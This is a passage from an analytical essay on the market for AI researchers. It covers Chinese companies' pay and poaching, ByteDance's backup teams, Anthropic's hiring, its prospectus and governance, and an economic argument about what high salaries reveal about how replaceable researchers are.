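Other Chinese companies have had much more trouble keeping people. Few people have the right experience, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the hiring contest. It quotes a recruiter called York, who says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. A personnel manager at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names.

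Recruiters earn more when employers believe people are scarce, so York's figure may be low. The pay that 华尔街见闻 describes does suggest a real shortage, however:

| Group | Pay in yuan | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures on a company's model team | Sometimes over 100 million a year | A few at each company |
| Well-known researchers | Over 10 million a year | 10 to 20 at each large company |
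| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more a year | Several dozen at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million a year | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | Not given |

An ordinary researcher would have accepted a little over 1 million yuan the year before. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month. The best-paid interns now earn that much in two days.

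The shortage is partly due to how few places there are to learn. Allen told 凤凰网 that only about ten organisations in China were still investing steadily in pre-training. If York is right, there are about 20 potential leaders for each. People need access to 10,000 chips to learn to run training at that scale, so the number of experienced people can't grow much faster than the number of large projects. The supply has still grown a lot since 2021. At the end of that year, only about 200 people worldwide had helped build a model of GPT-3's size. Five years later, China alone may have that many people who could lead the training of a much larger one.

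Employers value these people mainly for knowing what they call the recipe, meaning decisions such as how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which small tricks matter. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so knowing which experiments failed elsewhere can be worth more than several researchers' salaries. In 2024 Zhou Chang, who had run pre-training for Alibaba's models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance, which soon made rapid progress in that area. According to 华尔街见闻, this progress laid the foundation for Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator.

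These moves also spread technical knowledge between companies. Alibaba lost an advantage when Zhou left, but two Chinese companies then knew how to do his work. Some candidates reveal technical details even before they change jobs, in interviews. This makes each person's knowledge less rare and helps explain why no Chinese company has stayed ahead for long.

ByteDance's model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 technical staff in about a year, and 凤凰网 reports that nearly 30 of them joined the same large Chinese company. Allen thought the losses looked worse than they were because Seed is so big. A ByteDance employee told 华尔街见闻 that in some core areas Seed keeps two teams of similar ability, so that if a rival hires the whole of one, the other can take over.

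ByteDance is in effect paying for a second team to make its staff replaceable. This is expensive, but salaries are a small part of the cost of a frontier model, so a second team may be reasonable insurance. OpenAI had something similar by accident in 2020, because the people who had built its Dota 2 system could move to language models. A start-up usually can't afford a spare team, which is one reason the same person can be much harder to replace there.

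ByteDance also had reason to think experience mattered. The first head of Seed was a senior engineer who had worked mainly on search, recommendations and advertising. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini, after its founder, Zhang Yiming, had spent eight months persuading him. DeepSeek shows that a company can train its own experts, but ByteDance, which had far more money, still preferred to hire someone who had already done the job.

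### Anthropic's recruits and its prospectus

Anthropic has generally gained from such moves. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that for every engineer who left Anthropic for DeepMind, nearly eleven went the other way. DeepMind's larger staff and Anthropic's faster growth partly explain this imbalance. Researchers also had reasons besides pay to move. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who moved in March 2025 after seven years at Google, wrote that he had found it increasingly hard to publish his work at DeepMind.

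Google's Gemini models nevertheless remained among the best in the world, so the company must have replaced these people reasonably well or already had enough others. Some of these departures may have mattered more to Anthropic than to Google, because a researcher who was one of hundreds at DeepMind could have had much more influence at a smaller company.

Keeping these people is expensive. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's personnel costs at more than $100,000 per employee per month, or $1.2 million a year. Because such figures often include shares, few employees can have received that much in cash. At that rate, 5,000 employees would cost about $6 billion a year.

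Compute costs Anthropic far more than staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds up the company's commitments to buy computing power and gets roughly $800 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, or about 13 times the cost of staff. At that rate, raising everyone's pay by half would increase Anthropic's total spending by less than 4%.

The prospectus describes Anthropic's people as both a strength and a risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, and that Dario Amodei's reputation is one of them. Mowshowitz discusses the company's dependence on its staff under the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". The heading adapts a slogan that OpenAI's employees posted in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened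 to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. The board agreed because it could not have replaced nearly all of the employees at once, even though it could have replaced any one of them.

Warnings of this kind are limited evidence of how much a company depends on particular people. Companies going public routinely say that they depend on key employees, partly because shareholders could sue if one left and the company had not mentioned the risk. Mowshowitz calls most of any such filing "repetitious boilerplate".

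The rules on who controls the company are more informative, because Anthropic had to design them. Anthropic gave the founders' joint company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz reads the rules to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The company has thus planned for the founders' departure as owners and managers, but these rules don't cover who would replace Kaplan or McCandlish as researchers.

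Nolan quotes another warning in the prospectus, that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". If that continues, the company will depend less on how many researchers it has, though it may depend more on the few who decide what the models work on.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo pointed out in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires or even billionaires. People that rich can afford to retire, start companies or give up work they have come to doubt. A large wave of departures in 2027 would be a better test of replaceability than most, because many people would leave for reasons unrelated to how their projects were going.

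### What very high pay measures

An employer's offer depends on how much the person would add to its profits, which can be an enormous amount even if the person is only slightly better than the next candidate. A $250 million offer therefore doesn't show that nobody else could do the job.

Part of the reason is scale. If an engineer finds a way to save a fraction of a company's compute, then

value of the engineer = compute budget × fraction saved

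Suppose an engineer can save a tenth of one percent of spending on compute. On Anthropic's commitments of $800 billion, that would be $800 million over the years they cover. On GPT-3's final training run, which outsiders have estimated cost between about $5 million and $12 million, the same engineer would have saved between $5,000 and $12,000. The comparison is rough because not all of Anthropic's compute is for research and training, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

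Economists have found the same effect among chief executives. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that if the 250th-largest American company had replaced its chief executive with the most talented one in the country, its value would have risen by only 0.016%. They attributed a sixfold rise in executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 entirely to a sixfold rise in the size of large companies, so by their account pay could rise that much without executives becoming any harder to replace.

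A race raises pay further. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $1 trillion, and hiring a certain researcher would raise either company's chance of winning it by 0.05 percentage points. Each would be willing to pay up to $500 million. But one of the two will win the market whichever hires the researcher, perhaps a few days earlier, so most of the $500 million is one company's gain at the other's expense. Hiring from a rival can be worthwhile even if the recruit achieves nothing, as long as the rival is worse off. An employee of a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people. It tried to hire them and, if they refused, encouraged them to start companies and offered to help them find investors.

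A sudden rise in pay also tells us surprisingly little about the replacement share. In the earlier model, the rise in pay is the rise in demand for workers divided by s + d, the elasticities of supply and demand added together. Suppose employers open enough posts to raise demand by 40%, and pay doubles. Then s + d must be 0.4. (The formula is meant for small changes, so this is only approximate.) But the replacement share is s / (s + d), and the rise in pay doesn't tell us how the 0.4 divides between the two:

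| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Rise in pay | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 100% | 3/4 |

A recruiter would see no difference between the two markets, but three times as many newcomers would enter the field in one as in the other. The doubling of ordinary researchers' pay in China is therefore consistent with both. But it suggests that neither workers nor employers can adjust quickly, as one would expect when experience takes years to gain.

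Some employers have said that pay can differ far more than skill. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had thrown a dart and hit that person's name. He had an obvious interest in keeping pay down, but Meta's recruiters could not have known exactly who was best at companies where they had never worked.

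Pay in 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to how replaceable Anthropic's founders were when they left OpenAI. In 2021, budgets were thousands of times smaller, few companies were competing for researchers, and nobody knew whether language models would make much money. The founders' fortunes are an even worse guide, because they come mostly from owning shares in a company that succeeded. If investors had valued Anthropic at a tenth as much, those shares would be worth a tenth as much for the same work.

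Some of the most expensive researchers of 2025 were also not yet available to hire in 2021. Deitke was 24 when he accepted Meta's $250 million offer, so he was about 20 when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.
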